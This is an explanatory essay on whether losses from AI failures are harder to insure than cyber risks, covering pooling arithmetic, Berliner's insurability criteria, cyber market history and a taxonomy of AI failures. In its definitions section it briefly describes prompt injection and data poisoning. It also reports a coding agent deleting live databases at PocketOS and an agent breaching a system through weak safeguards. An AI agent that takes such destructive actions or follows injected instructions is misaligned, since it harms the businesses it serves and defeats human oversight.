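# The argument that AI failures are harder to insure than cyber risks

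## The study's claim and how insurance works

Cyber insurance pays companies for losses when their computer systems or data are attacked or break down. Insurers have sold it for more than two decades. Now that companies let artificial intelligence answer customers and approve payments, they can also lose money without an attacker being involved. For example, a chatbot may promise a refund that the company doesn't offer, or a bank's loan-screening model may wrongly reject applicants, who then sue. AI failures are losses like these, which come from what an AI system outputs, decides or does. Many companies would like insurance against them, but it is not clear that insurers can provide it the way they do for cyber risk.

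According to a November 2026 study in *China Finance Review International*, insurers cannot simply treat the risk of AI failure like traditional cyber risk, and the difference makes AI failure harder to cover.

The argument contains two claims, that AI failures differ from cyber risks and that they are harder to insure, and each needs its own evidence. The difference is easier to establish. CyberCube, a firm that models cyber risk for insurers, points out that AI can do harm through a false or flawed output while working as its designers intended, with nobody malicious involved. This doesn't show that AI failures are harder to insure, since fire and hail also differ and insurers cover both. The second claim requires an account of what insurers need from a risk, and a reason to think that AI failure meets those needs less well than cyber risk does. Cyber risk is itself difficult to insure,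 so a list of the problems with insuring AI proves little unless it is compared with the same list for cyber.

The study's claim concerns damage done by a company's own AI, or by AI that the company relies on. It excludes AI-enabled attacks, such as a thief using AI to write a more convincing fraudulent email. The victim of such an attack may not use any AI at all, and the loss belongs with cyber risk.

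### Pooling and the premium

An insurer collects a small, certain payment from each of many customers and pays a large sum to the few who suffer a loss. This works because the total loss of a big group is much easier to predict than the loss of any one member.

Take 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million, and suppose that one firm's bad luck has no bearing on another's. The expected loss is 1% of $1 million, or $10,000 per firm per year. No firm ever actually loses $10,000, though. It loses nothing in 99 years out of 100 and a million in the other one. Statisticians measure this kind of spread with the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance between an outcome and the average. For a loss of size *L* that happens with probability *p*, the formula is

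*L* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)) = $1,000,000 × √(0.01 × 0.99) ≈ $99,500.

So a single firm faces a spread ten times as large as its expected loss.

If the firms share their losses equally, each pays the average loss. When losses are independent, their variances (the squares of the standard deviations) add up. The variance of the total is therefore 1,000 times that of one firm, so its standard deviation is √1,000, or about 32, times as large. Dividing the total among 1,000 firms gives the average loss a standard deviation of $99,500 / √1,000, or about $3,150. Pooling therefore makes each firm's yearly cost much more predictable, but the expected loss is still $10,000 per firm, and about ten firms a year still suffer a million-dollar loss.

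The effect depends heavily on the size of the pool. The last column of the table below gives the money per firm that an insurer must hold to pay every claim in all but the worst year in 200, the standard under European Union solvency rules.

| Firms in the pool | Expected loss per firm | Standard deviation of the average loss | Funds needed per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10,000 | $99,500 | $1,000,000 |
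| 10 | $10,000 | $31,500 | $100,000 |
| 100 | $10,000 | $9,950 | $40,000 |
| 1,000 | $10,000 | $3,150 | $19,000 |
| 10,000 | $10,000 | $995 | about $12,700 |

To set the premium, the price of the cover, the insurer starts with the expected loss and adds a loading for its costs, its capital and its own uncertainty. Suppose that running the business (selling policies, handling claims) costs $3,000 per firm. With 1,000 firms, the insurer needs $19,000 per firm in funds and expects to pay out $10,000, so investors have to provide the remaining $9,000. If they want 10% a year for putting that money at risk, the loading for capital is $900. The premium is then $13,900, before the insurer adds anything for uncertainty about these numbers.

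A firm may pay $13,900 to insure against a 1% chance of losing $1 million, an expected loss of $10,000, because the full loss could ruin it. Daniel Bernoulli proposed in 1738 that the value of money to its owner grows with the logarithm of wealth, so each extra dollar matters less the more one has. The rule is crude for a company, but it gives a rough sense of the amounts involved. Under this rule, a firm worth $1.2 million would pay up to about $21,300 a year to avoid the risk. A firm worth $10 million would pay only about $10,530, so at a price of $13,900 it would do better to carry the risk itself.

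With a pool of ten firms, the insurer needs $100,000 per firm and expects to pay out $10,000, so the loading for capital rises to $9,000 and the premium to $22,000. The smaller firm will pay at most $21,300, so it doesn't buy insurance, even though it would have in the earlier pool and its risk hasn't changed. Insurability in this sense is the gap between the lowest premium on which an insurer can survive and the highest premium buyers will pay. Anything that raises the first or lowers the second makes a risk harder to insure, and if the first exceeds the second, the market disappears.

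In a survey by the Geneva Association, an insurance industry research body, more than 90% of businesses said they needed insurance against AI-related risks, and over two thirds said they would pay at least 10% more in premiums for it. Their answers did not commit them to buying it, however, and an extra 10% on an existing premium may fall well short of what a cautious insurer would charge.

The example also assumes that the insurer knows the 1% figure. In practice, the insurer has to estimate it, usually from past claims. An insurer that watched 1,000 firms for one year and counted ten losses could say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is between about 0.5% and 1.8%, so its expected loss per firm could be anywhere from about $5,000 to $18,000.

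A bigger pool averages out bad luck, but it doesn't correct a wrong estimate, which applies to every policy at once. If the true rate is 2%, an ordinary year brings $20 million in claims. The insurer has only $19.9 million to pay them, made up of $10.9 million in premiums after running costs and $9 million of investors' capital, so it would be wiped out. Selling more policies would only make the loss more certain. An insurer that doubts its estimate therefore adds a loading for uncertainty to its price, and if it doubts the estimate enough, it may decline to quote at all.

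The table also assumes that the firms' losses are independent. If one event can hit many of the firms at once, which insurers call accumulation risk, the average loss no longer becomes steadily more predictable as the pool grows.

Insurers have several ways to make a difficult risk easier to cover. With a deductible, the customer pays the first part of each loss, which gives it a reason to be careful. A limit caps what the insurer can owe. An exclusion removes a named kind of loss from the policy, as most property policies do with war. Insurers also buy their own insurance, called reinsurance, to pass on part of the risk. Each of these makes cover cheaper or safer to provide, but the first three also make it worth less to the buyer.

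### Berliner's nine criteria

The standard checklist for whether a risk is insurable comes from Baruch Berliner's *Limits of Insurability of Risks* (1982). Of its nine criteria, the first five are actuarial, the next two concern the market, and the last two concern law and society. The right-hand column shows how each applies to the pool of 1,000 firms.

| Criterion | Meaning | The 1,000 firms |
|---|---|---|
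| Randomness of loss | Losses happen by chance, independently of one another, at a rate that the insurer can estimate | Yes, by assumption |
| Maximum possible loss | The insurer can survive the worst case | $1 million per firm; a year in which all 1,000 lose is practically impossible |
| Average loss per event | A typical loss is moderate in size | $1 million, against about $10.9 million a year in premiums after costs |
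| Loss exposure | Losses occur often enough, across enough customers, to pool and to learn from | About ten a year |
| Information asymmetry | The customer does not know much more about the risk than the insurer, and does not grow careless once it has cover | None, by assumption |
| Insurance premium | The price covers the insurer's costs and buyers can afford it | $13,900, which the smaller firm would pay |
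| Cover limits | The cap on payment leaves buyers with cover worth having | The policy pays the whole loss |
| Public policy | The cover does not offend the public interest, for instance by rewarding crime | Left out |
| Legal restrictions | The law allows insurers to sell the cover | Left out |

The risk in the example fits the list's criteria well because it was designed to. Real risks seldom do, but insurers cover many of them anyway. For example, owners insure only a small share of the satellites launched each year, mostly the expensive ones. A small number of very large risks is hard to pool, so underwriters split each one among many companies and charge high premiums. The list is therefore more useful for predicting where insurers will have trouble than for deciding whether a risk can be insured.

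Fixing a weakness on one criterion also tends to create a weakness on another, which a count of passes and failures can hide. An insurer that fears an enormous loss can cap its payment at $100,000. This limits the maximum possible loss, but the cover limit may then be too low for a buyer who fears losing $1 million. An insurer unsure of the loss rate can double its premium, but this makes the policy less affordable.

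Writers on AI insurance often use this list. Jia, Eling and Wang (2025) assessed the insurability of generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code, in a report for the Geneva Association. According to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the report found that generative AI fails three of nine criteria outright and strains five more. The comparison with cyber risk depends on whether cyber risk would do much better in the same assessment.

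### The argument in premises

The steps below reconstruct the reasoning that the study's claim depends on. The wording is not the study's own.

1. Insurers need losses that they can estimate, that are largely independent and bounded, and whose causes they can observe.
2. Cyber risk meets these needs well enough to support a working market.
3. AI failure meets them less well.
4. So AI failure is harder to insure than cyber risk.

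Most of the needs in the opening premise follow from the arithmetic above. The exception is the need for observable causes, which has no row of its own in Berliner's table. Insurers need to know the cause of a loss because policies pay according to cause. If a company ships thousands of faulty orders, the insurer has to know whether a hacker, a careless employee or the ordering model was responsible to tell which policy, if any, applies. It also needs the cause to classify the claim correctly, because next year's estimates depend on that classification.

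"Need" is too strong, as the satellites show. A safer premise is that the worse a risk fits, the larger the loading, the tighter the limits and the fewer the buyers. This weaker premise is enough to support the conclusion that AI failures are harder to insure than cyber risks.

The premise about AI failure has support on at least two of the needs of insurance, one of which is independence. The University of St. Gallen's *AI Resilience* (2026) presents a report with Zurich Insurance Group on how seemingly independent AI systems can share weaknesses, so that failures could spread across many businesses and whole industries. If that is right, an insurer with 1,000 customers may have far fewer independent risks.

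The evidence on estimation and observable causes comes from Allianz Commercial, Allianz's corporate insurance arm. *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that businesses rank AI as their second biggest risk in Allianz's annual survey, but AI doesn't reach the top 20 in the insurer's claims data. Allianz explains the gap by saying that AI losses are "frequently underreported, difficult to quantify or attribute". Many are classified as cyber, product liability, or directors and officers liability losses, and most insurers have no system yet for tracking them. Employees also use AI tools without approval, which leaves little trace of AI's part in a loss. Michael Daum, who leads Allianz's center for AI claims, says the confirmed losses are almost certainly only a small part of the total.

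A less dramatic explanation for the same gap is that people worry about AI more than it has cost them so far. The claims data can't show which explanation is right because the labels are missing. Either way, insurers would struggle to set a price, because the true loss rate could be tiny or several times the recorded one, and that kind of uncertainty made the 1,000-firm pool fail. But poor labels don't show that AI failures go uncovered, since any loss an insurer has already paid under a cyber or liability policy was insured, whether or not the insurer meant to cover it.

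Most of this evidence doesn't compare AI with cyber risk, as the premise requires. Allianz and the St. Gallen report describe only AI. CyberCube does compare the two, but it lists single points of failure, human error and data loss as common to both, which is a problem for the argument. A weakness shared across AI systems makes AI failures harder to insure than cyber risks only to the extent that it is worse than the weaknesses shared across ordinary software. CyberCube also calls AI more than an evolution of cyber risk and argues that insurers need new frameworks for it. However, it sells risk models to insurers, so it has little reason to resist the conclusion that the old frameworks are inadequate.

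Some features of AI failures may make them easier to insure than cyber risks. Cyber criminals change their methods in response to their victims' defenses, which makes last year's claims a poor guide to next year's. When a chatbot misstates a refund policy, there is no such adversary, although its maker may replace the underlying model every few months, which also makes past claims less useful. Many AI errors are also small and frequent, and pooling handles such losses best. An insurer could plausibly sell a policy that pays up to $100,000 for a chatbot's false promises but refuse to cover everything a company's AI might do. If so, the conclusion could hold for some kinds of AI failure but not others.

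The remaining premise, about cyber risk, is the easiest to accept without scrutiny. In its support, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on insurance for the most advanced AI systems, uses figures from US state insurance regulators to show that cyber insurance has been and remains profitable overall. It concludes that *aggregate* pricing models are working (emphasis in the original). But an insurer can charge the right total while overcharging careful customers and undercharging careless ones. The 1,000-firm pool, for example, would break even at the same average price if half the firms ran no risk and the other half ran double.

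The cyber insurance market took roughly 20 years to mature, according to CSIS, and did so without building the infrastructure to verify what customers tell their insurers. This suggests that a market can work despite information asymmetry, which CSIS regards as the most fundamental of AI's failures under Berliner's test. AI insurers might also manage without verification, though cyber insurers may have just been lucky.

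Luck is hard to rule out because profit is weak evidence about rare disasters. Suppose a cyber catastrophe large enough to wipe out many years of profit has a 2% chance of happening in any given year. The chance of seeing none in 20 years is 0.98^20, or about 67%, so insurers who had badly underpriced the catastrophe would probably still have two decades of healthy accounts.

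## What cyber insurance covers and how its market developed

A paper from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, divides the incidents that cause cyber losses into malicious and non-malicious ones (Currat, Perry and Yong, *Cyber insurance unpacked*, 2026).

Malicious incidents include data theft and ransomware, which is software that locks a company's files until it pays. Non-malicious incidents come from mistakes and technical faults. In July 2024, for example, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Malicious incidents outnumber non-malicious ones by about three to one in data from the reinsurer Munich Re, but non-malicious incidents made up a third of Allianz's large claims (those above €1 million) in 2024.

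Cyber insurers already pay for many losses that no attacker caused, so the lack of an attacker can't by itself make AI failures harder to insure.

### What a policy pays for

A cyber policy covers a company's own losses and its liability to others. The usual parts are as follows.

| Part of the cover | What it pays for | Whose loss |
|---|---|---|
| Incident response | Investigators, lawyers, notices to customers | The company's own |
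| Business interruption | Income lost and extra costs while systems are down | The company's own |
| Extortion | Ransoms and the cost of responding to the demand | The company's own |
| Data restoration | Recovering or replacing data and software | The company's own |
| Security and privacy liability | Claims by people whom a breach has harmed, and legal defense | Other people's |
| Regulatory proceedings | Legal defense, and fines where the law allows insurers to pay them | Other people's or the state's |
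| Media liability | Claims over material that the company distributes, such as copyright claims | Other people's |

For most of these parts, the policy pays only after an event specified in its wording, called the trigger. The usual trigger is a security failure, meaning that someone got into the company's systems without permission or malicious software ran on them. Some policies add system failure, which covers unplanned outages that no attacker caused. If an online shop's payment system goes down for a day, both kinds of policy pay if a hacker caused the outage, but only a policy with the system failure trigger pays if an employee botched an update. If the shop's chatbot promises refunds that the shop doesn't offer, it is doubtful that either trigger has occurred, because all the shop's systems may be running normally.

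A company can also lose income when a supplier's systems fail. Cover for this loss isn't standard, and it often extends only to suppliers named in the policy. One such failure, an outage at Amazon's cloud computing service in October 2025, affected about 70,000 organizations.

Business interruption cover usually has a waiting period, often 8 to 12 hours, during which the company bears its own losses. The Amazon outage lasted around 15 hours, according to Pain and Romanosky's 2026 Geneva Association report, *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance*. A shop losing $10,000 an hour would have lost $150,000. With a 12-hour waiting period, it could claim for the last three hours, or $30,000, though some policies cover losses from the first hour once the waiting period is over. Waiting periods protect insurers from accumulation risk, because an outage that hits thousands of customers at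 once often ends within hours.

Policy limits also leave customers with part of the loss. Currat and colleagues cite an anecdotal estimate that the largest companies can buy up to about $750 million of cover. That would have paid for about a quarter of the $2.87 billion that UnitedHealth, an American health insurer, said a 2024 attack cost it.

Most policies also exclude war, hostile acts by states, and failures of infrastructure such as power grids. They leave physical damage and injury to other kinds of insurance. They often don't cover fraud either. In January 2024, fraudsters used AI-generated video to impersonate the finance chief of the engineering firm Arup and persuaded an employee to transfer $25.6 million. Because nobody had broken into Arup's systems, a loss like that may belong under a crime policy instead.

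### NotPetya and the end of silent cover

Insurers began selling cyber cover in the mid-to-late 1990s, at first for claims by customers and business partners over online content or data breaches. They later added policyholders' own losses. Meanwhile, they carried cyber risk in policies that didn't mention it, which they call silent cyber cover. For example, a property policy with no clause about malware might cover all damage except what it excluded.

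In June 2017, the NotPetya attack showed how much cyber risk insurers were carrying under policies that weren't written for it. The malware spread first in Ukraine, then through corporate networks around the world, destroying data. One estimate puts the damage at over $10 billion, of which insurers have covered about $3 billion. Around 85% of the insured losses came through property policies that neither explicitly included nor excluded cyber attacks. Insurers had based the premiums for those policies on risks like fires and storms, and had charged nothing for the risk of malware.

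Some insurers refused to pay NotPetya claims, citing their war exclusions, because the American and British governments had blamed the Russian military for the attack. The drug maker Merck, which had told shareholders it lost $870 million, sued its property insurers. A New Jersey court ruled for Merck in December 2021, holding that Merck could reasonably read the exclusion as applying only to traditional warfare and that the insurers could have rewritten it if they wanted to exclude cyber attacks. An appeals court agreed in 2023, and the remaining parties settled in January 2024. The food company Mondelez had settled a similar dispute with Zurich in 2022.

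By then, insurers were rewriting their policies. In 2019 Lloyd's of London, an insurance market, told its members to state in every policy whether it covered cyber losses. Many insurers excluded these losses from property policies and sold the cover separately, either as a cyber policy or as a paid addition to an existing policy. Lloyd's later issued guidance on excluding state-backed attacks from cyber policies, even when there is no war. Courts may not yet have tested these exclusions, and an insurer that relies on one may have to show that a state was behind the attack.

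Silent cover has shrunk a great deal but hasn't disappeared. In a 2022 exercise, British regulators asked insurers to estimate their losses from three imagined cyber disasters, and silent cover accounted for about 7% of the estimated losses in each. In Bermuda, where many reinsurers are based, half of the insurance groups still had some silent cyber exposure, according to a December 2025 report by the regulator.

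### Ransomware and stricter underwriting

Ransomware claims on dedicated cyber policies then rose sharply during the Covid-19 pandemic, when remote working left many companies exposed. Attackers also began stealing data before locking it, so even victims with good backups had a reason to pay.

Insurers raised their prices, lowered their caps on coverage for ransomware losses and asked for stronger defenses. These defenses included multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, and networks divided into sections so that an intruder can't reach everything.

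Much of the market's growth from 2014 to 2022 came from higher prices. Premiums grew by 27% a year, to almost seven times their 2014 level. Pain and Romanosky estimate that, after adjusting for price changes, growth was only 7% a year, or about 70% over the whole period. Since 2022 prices have fallen, and premiums have grown by 7% a year, or 15% after the same adjustment.

This episode is probably the best evidence that a market for cyber insurance can work. Most cyber policies last one year, so insurers that had charged too little could soon raise prices and change terms. Enough customers accepted the new terms for the market to keep growing.

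### The market in 2026

Cyber insurance is still a small business, accounting for around 1% of all property and casualty premiums. Worldwide cyber premiums came to $15.3 billion in 2024, double the 2020 figure, and the data firm GlobalData forecasts $16.6 billion for 2026.

The most detailed figures come from US state regulators. Insurers collected about $9.46 billion in US cyber premiums in 2025, according to *Cyber Insurance Losses Rise As Prices Keep Falling, NAIC Report Shows* (Hinton, 2026). The loss ratio, the share of premiums that goes on claims, rose from 48.7% to 53%, its highest level since the pandemic. The imaginary pool of 1,000 firms had a loss ratio of 72% ($10,000 of expected claims on a premium of $13,900), so by that measure cyber insurers still have plenty of room for costs and profit. But they also need a larger margin to cover a possible catastrophe, which isn't reflected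 in an ordinary year's claims.

Loss ratios among the largest insurance groups ranged from under 4% at Starr to 88% at Berkshire Hathaway. A few large claims could explain much of that range, so it doesn't show that some insurers judge the risk better than others.

Insurance covers about 1% of the world's economic losses from cyber incidents, according to an estimate cited by Currat and colleagues. The figure is rough because estimates of total losses range from about $1 trillion to more than $10 trillion a year, but the order of magnitude is plausible. If insurers paid out half of the $15.3 billion they collected in 2024, they would cover less than 1% of even the lowest estimate.

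The broker Willis analyzed 4,650 cyber claims and found that 92% of the potentially covered losses that customers reported fell within their policies. For insured small and medium-sized firms in the US, Canada and the UK, insurers pay nearly 70% of the average cost of an incident. However, only 10% to 20% of firms of that size in North America and Europe have a policy, compared with 60% to 70% of large companies.

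Insurers say they could sell more cyber insurance, and Currat and colleagues think weak demand explains more of the gap than limited supply does. In a 2024 Munich Re survey on why businesses don't buy it, the most common reason was price, at 33%, which bears on whether the risk is insurable. Another reason, given by 26% of respondents, was that they hadn't known cyber insurance existed, which isn't a problem with the risk itself.

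### What underwriters can and cannot see

An underwriter, who decides whether to accept a risk and on what terms, starts with a company's industry, size, software and cloud providers. The company also answers a questionnaire about its defenses, such as how quickly it installs fixes for known software flaws, who can log in to which systems, and whether it keeps backups. Automated scans then check the company's internet-facing systems for outdated software and open entry points.

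The scans are useful because many attackers use the same entry points. The insurer Coalition traced 45% of its 2024 ransomware claims to virtual private networks, which let employees connect from outside, and another 18% to remote desktop software. If a scan finds a weakness in either, the insurer can warn the customer before an attack. In March 2024, insurers told customers about a flaw in Citrix software and how to patch it.

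But an outside scan can't show whether backups work or how well staff would cope with an outage. For much of this, insurers rely on what the customer tells them. Pain and Romanosky describe a study by Dingchen Ning of the University of St. Gallen, who examined data from one of the largest US brokers for 2019 to 2022. Companies' survey answers helped predict whether they obtained insurance, while security scores from outside vendors did not. The scores also had little effect on premiums. Insurers seemed to control their risk mainly by capping the amount of cover, especially for large companies.

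Insurers may have improved their practices since 2022, and some may have had no access to the scores, but the findings fit CSIS's account that the market matured without insurers verifying their customers' answers.

Insurers have more difficulty with events that hit many customers at once. An insurer may know which cloud provider a customer uses but not which companies that provider depends on. Past claims are of limited help because no cyber event has yet been large enough to test the whole market. Insurers therefore simulate disasters with models that come mostly from three specialist firms, and these models can give different results for the same set of policies.

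The cost of an event can be hard to establish even after it happens. Estimates of insured losses from the Amazon outage ranged from $38 million to $581 million. Currat and colleagues think it is unclear whether the lack of data leads insurers to charge too little or too much for cyber cover.

Insurers have passed much of this uncertainty on to reinsurers, paying them roughly 50% to 75% of their cyber premiums between 2022 and 2024. The five largest reinsurers accounted for 62% of that business in 2025, so a large share of the losses from a catastrophe that hit many insurers would fall on the same few companies.

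### The effect of AI-enabled attacks

AI may be making cyber risk harder to insure. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, found thousands of unknown flaws across all major operating systems and web browsers, and could write working attacks without human help. CrowdStrike puts the average time before attackers exploit a flaw at about 10 hours, down from 2.3 years in 2018. A security check at the start of a one-year policy is less useful if attackers can exploit a new flaw within a day.

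Defenders can use these models too. Mozilla used early access to Mythos to fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser. Currat and colleagues leave open whether attackers or defenders will gain more, but *Cyber-Insurance Growth Brings Rising Underwriting Risks* (2026) reports that the rating agency Fitch expects flaws to multiply in the near to medium term faster than companies can fix them.

Recent incident reports give some evidence that AI may be increasing cyberattacks. According to Insurance Journal's *AI Advances Coincide With Sharp Rise in Cyber Incidents, Marsh Data Shows* (2026), clients of the broker Marsh reported 48 cyber incidents in the last two weeks of May and 105 in the last two weeks of October. Marsh's Meredith Schnur attributes "a significant number" of them to AI, but she gave no count, and the comparison covers only two short periods. In *Ransomware Crews Haven't Needed AI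 To Get In* (Hinton, 2026), Lauren Winchester of the insurer Travelers says that most ransomware groups still manage with older methods, such as breaking in through vulnerable private networks or buying cheap access from other criminals.

The rise in incidents, whatever its cause, is straining a service that insurers promise their customers. *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (Satter, 2026) reports that some of the firms that investigate and contain attacks have begun turning victims away. A policy that pays for investigators is worth less if none are available, and if the wait prolongs an outage, the claim will be larger.

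Insurers raised cyber prices immediately during the ransomware surge, but in early 2026 US prices fell for the eighth quarter in a row even though losses were rising. S&P Global Ratings' *Soft Market, Hard Reality* describes a scenario in which underpricing continues until several years of losses force insurers to raise prices sharply, as they did in 2021. The rating agency AM Best, however, expects cyber insurance to remain profitable, according to Risk & Insurance's *Global Cyber Insurance Market Holds Stable Outlook Despite Softening Rates* (2026).

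The premise that cyber risk supports a working market therefore holds only for ordinary incidents, up to a limit, and for the minority of companies that buy cover. This is a modest standard for judging whether AI failures can be insured. Insurers reached it partly by excluding the losses they feared most, so a fair comparison has to let them do the same with AI. If AI-enabled attacks make cyber risk harder to insure, the gap between the two could narrow without AI failures becoming any easier to cover.

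## What counts as an AI failure

An AI failure is a loss from what an AI system outputs, decides or does. For example, an online shop suffers one if its chatbot offers a $500 bicycle for $50 and the shop has to honor the price. The shop could lose the same $450 in three other ways that are easy to confuse with an AI failure.

In an AI-enabled attack, a thief uses AI to clone the owner's voice and phones a clerk to order the discount. Law360's *AI Executive Scam Case Highlights Cyber Coverage Limits* describes a November 2026 indictment that accuses scammers of trying to defraud companies of at least $129 million using deepfakes (AI-generated imitations) of executives.

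In prompt injection, an attacker sends a message that tricks a chatbot into ignoring its rules, such as a shop's pricing rules. Attackers can also corrupt the data a model learns from, which is called data poisoning. S&P Global Ratings distinguishes the danger that AI makes attacks cheaper and faster from the danger that AI systems give criminals something new to attack.

In an ordinary software fault, such as a programmer leaving a zero off a price list, every customer sees the wrong price until someone corrects it. An AI chatbot may quote the correct price of $500 to 999 customers and $50 to the next one. Engineers can't trace that error to a faulty line of code, because the model learned its behavior from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote.

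This definition is narrower than what some insurers count as AI losses. Hinton describes four categories that Allianz uses. Only "direct" AI losses, in which a system's own mistake, decision or output causes the harm, match AI failures. "AI-accelerated" losses come from deepfake fraud and automated attacks. "AI-related" losses include lawsuits over AI washing, in which a company's executives make false statements that exaggerate its use of AI. "AI-dependency" losses occur when a failure elsewhere leaves a company without the AI it relies on and it copes badly. A total for all four would be a poor measure of how often AI systems fail.

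The same caution applies to the Geneva Association's finding that generative AI fails three of Berliner's nine criteria. Jia and colleagues count copyright infringement and cybersecurity problems among the risks of generative AI, so their assessment covers more than AI failures.

### The main kinds

The most familiar AI failures are false outputs. Language models write by predicting likely text, so they sometimes produce hallucinations, statements that sound right but are false. *AI Catastrophe Risk: Machine State of Mind*, a 2026 CyberCube report by Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum, cites the consulting firm Deloitte. In 2025 Deloitte partly refunded the Australian government for a report costing about A$440,000, in which an OpenAI model had invented citations, experts and a legal quotation. Insurers were already considering this kind of loss. In mid-2025 the Lloyd's Market Association surveyed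 its members about AI loss scenarios that included bad AI advice to clients.

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found hallucination rates of 22% to 94% across 26 leading models, as Hinton reports in *One AI Failure, Four Policies* (2026). These rates depend heavily on the test questions. They probably don't reflect everyday use, since few shops would keep a chatbot that misled even 22% of its customers.

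Other AI failures are biased decisions, which treat some groups worse than others without good reason. In the US case *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant alleges that AI used in hiring discriminated by age. Suppose a hiring tool accepts 30% of applicants under 40 but only 18% of equally qualified applicants over 40. Any one rejected applicant might have failed with a fair tool too, so the bias shows up only when someone compares many results. But if 10,000 people over 40 applied, the tool rejected about 1,200 more of them than it should have, and they could all sue together.

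An AI system's performance can also decline without anyone changing the system. A lender's model might be trained on data from years of low interest rates, when 3% of a certain group of borrowers defaulted. If rates rise and 6% default, the model will keep approving loans at a price that no longer covers the losses. Laux and colleagues call this model drift. *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (Zorz, 2026) presents an insurance lawyer's account of coverage gaps, including those for model failures over time. Such losses are difficult to insure partly because they have no clear date, while most policies cover a fixed period.

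The last main kind is a harmful action by an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks itself, for example by running programs or making payments. A person can decide not to follow a chatbot's bad advice, but an agent's mistake may take effect before anyone notices. Salangsang (2026) reports in *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* that a coding agent deleted live databases at the software company PocketOS in April 2026.

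According to research described in PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*, the risk is shifting from false chatbot answers to agents' actions. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company conducted the research with co-authors from Anthropic and OpenAI. Some people in the industry call these warnings overblown and see them as part of a campaign to sell new AI policies.

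Any of these failures can cause physical harm if the AI controls a machine. In 2025 a Florida jury found Tesla 33% liable for a fatal crash in which the driver was using its Autopilot system, and awarded $243 million.

### Causing a loss while working as designed

The central difference between AI failure and cyber risk is that an AI system can, as Laux and colleagues point out, do harm while working as designed, so there may be no attacker, breach or breakdown. When cyber insurers pay for an outage that no attacker caused, a computer system has still stopped working.

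A shop's chatbot can be working as designed even when it invents a discount. AI models work with probabilities, so their developers can try to make errors rare but can't guarantee that every answer will be right. Suppose a shop is satisfied with a chatbot that answers 999 out of 1,000 questions correctly, and customers ask it 2 million questions a year. The chatbot will give about 2,000 wrong answers while performing as well as the shop expected. If one in 100 of those wrong answers costs the shop $500, it will lose about $10,000 a year.

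A shop that can predict that its chatbot's wrong answers will cost $10,000 a year has little reason to insure against that loss, since the premium would be higher. It would want insurance for the rare wrong answer that leads to a million-dollar lawsuit. An insurer can't learn much about that risk from the chatbot's error rate, because the cost depends on what the customer does with the answer.

Insurers already cover some failures that, like those of AI, can happen without a breakdown or an attacker. They have long sold professional liability cover to accountants and doctors, who make mistakes in the course of ordinary work. An AI failure may therefore be less like a cyberattack than like bad professional advice, which insurers know how to price. The comparison is imperfect because thousands of companies may rely on the same model, while even a busy accountant has a limited number of clients.

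### CyberCube's framework

Laux and colleagues begin with CyberCube's description of a cyber catastrophe, which has four components: an attacker, the attacker's methods, a technology on which many companies depend, and the resulting losses. They then look at how AI fits into each.

AI risks easily fit the description of cyber risks when attackers use AI as a tool, since phishing with a deepfake is still phishing. They also largely fit when many companies rely on the same AI provider, because an outage there resembles an outage at a cloud provider. They fit less well when the AI itself acts. An AI agent doing an employee's work can accidentally cause harm during a legitimate task, and the losses may belong under professional, employment or product liability insurance.

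The report therefore proposes a broader framework with four dimensions. "Information" covers legal exposure from the design of an AI model, and "intelligence" covers bad outputs and decisions. "Tactics" covers the use of AI as a tool for harm, and "technology stack" covers failures among the suppliers and systems behind an AI product. These dimensions contain six families of events. The last column below applies the definition of AI failure to each family and isn't part of CyberCube's framework.

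| Event family | Dimension | What goes wrong | Example | AI failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media, regulatory and protected information | Information | The model's design or data creates legal exposure | Authors sued Anthropic over pirated books in its training data; $1.5 billion settlement | Mostly no |
| Output generation failure | Intelligence | AI gives a person bad information | Deloitte's report | Yes |
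| Automated decision failure | Intelligence | AI itself makes a bad decision | Lawsuit alleging that UnitedHealth's algorithm led it to deny care wrongly | Yes |
| AI physical perils | Intelligence and tactics | AI's decision causes physical harm | Tesla crash | Yes, unless someone used the AI to do harm |
| Adversarial exploitation | Tactics | Criminals use AI or trick it | Deepfake fraud at Arup | No |
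| Supply chain and dependency failure | Technology stack | A model or supplier fails or becomes unavailable | Temporary withdrawal of Anthropic's Fable 5 model | Only if a model's outputs cause the loss |

An image generator that reproduces a copyrighted picture for a customer counts as an AI failure because the output causes the loss. The lawsuit over pirated books doesn't involve an AI failure because the alleged wrong was the company's copying, not anything the model did later.

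CyberCube classifies the first four families as new to AI and the last three as effects of AI on cyber risk and crime. Physical perils fall in both groups. Half of the framework therefore overlaps with risks that insurers already know. AI and cyber risk also share weaknesses, such as single points of failure, and both can amplify existing threats.

Laux and colleagues also argue that AI blurs the line between malicious and accidental acts. If an agent breaks into a system, the breach is equally real whether someone ordered it or the agent's safeguards were too weak. This is a problem for cyber policies that require a security failure, but less so for those that also cover accidental outages.

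The framework sorts losses by cause but doesn't estimate how often they occur or how much they cost, so it gives little support to the claim that AI failures are harder to insure.

### The view that AI multiplies existing losses

Only months earlier, CyberCube had described AI as a change within cyber risk. Its *Rise of AI Demands New Approach to Cyber Underwriting* (2026), a summary of an April briefing, explains that AI is making attacks faster, larger and better coordinated. Criminals were exploiting common weaknesses, such as missing security updates, more quickly. On this view, AI increases losses that cyber insurers already cover.

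The briefing is about attackers' use of AI, while much of the later report is about what companies' own AI might do, so the two don't contradict each other. Both suggest that insurers need new ways to model risk, which CyberCube sells.

The insurer Chubb applies the same idea well beyond cyber, describing AI as "a multiplier across existing perils", including crime and liability, rather than a source of entirely new categories of claims. In a guide for companies' risk managers, Chubb expects many AI incidents to lead to familiar claims, such as fraud, negligent advice or discrimination.

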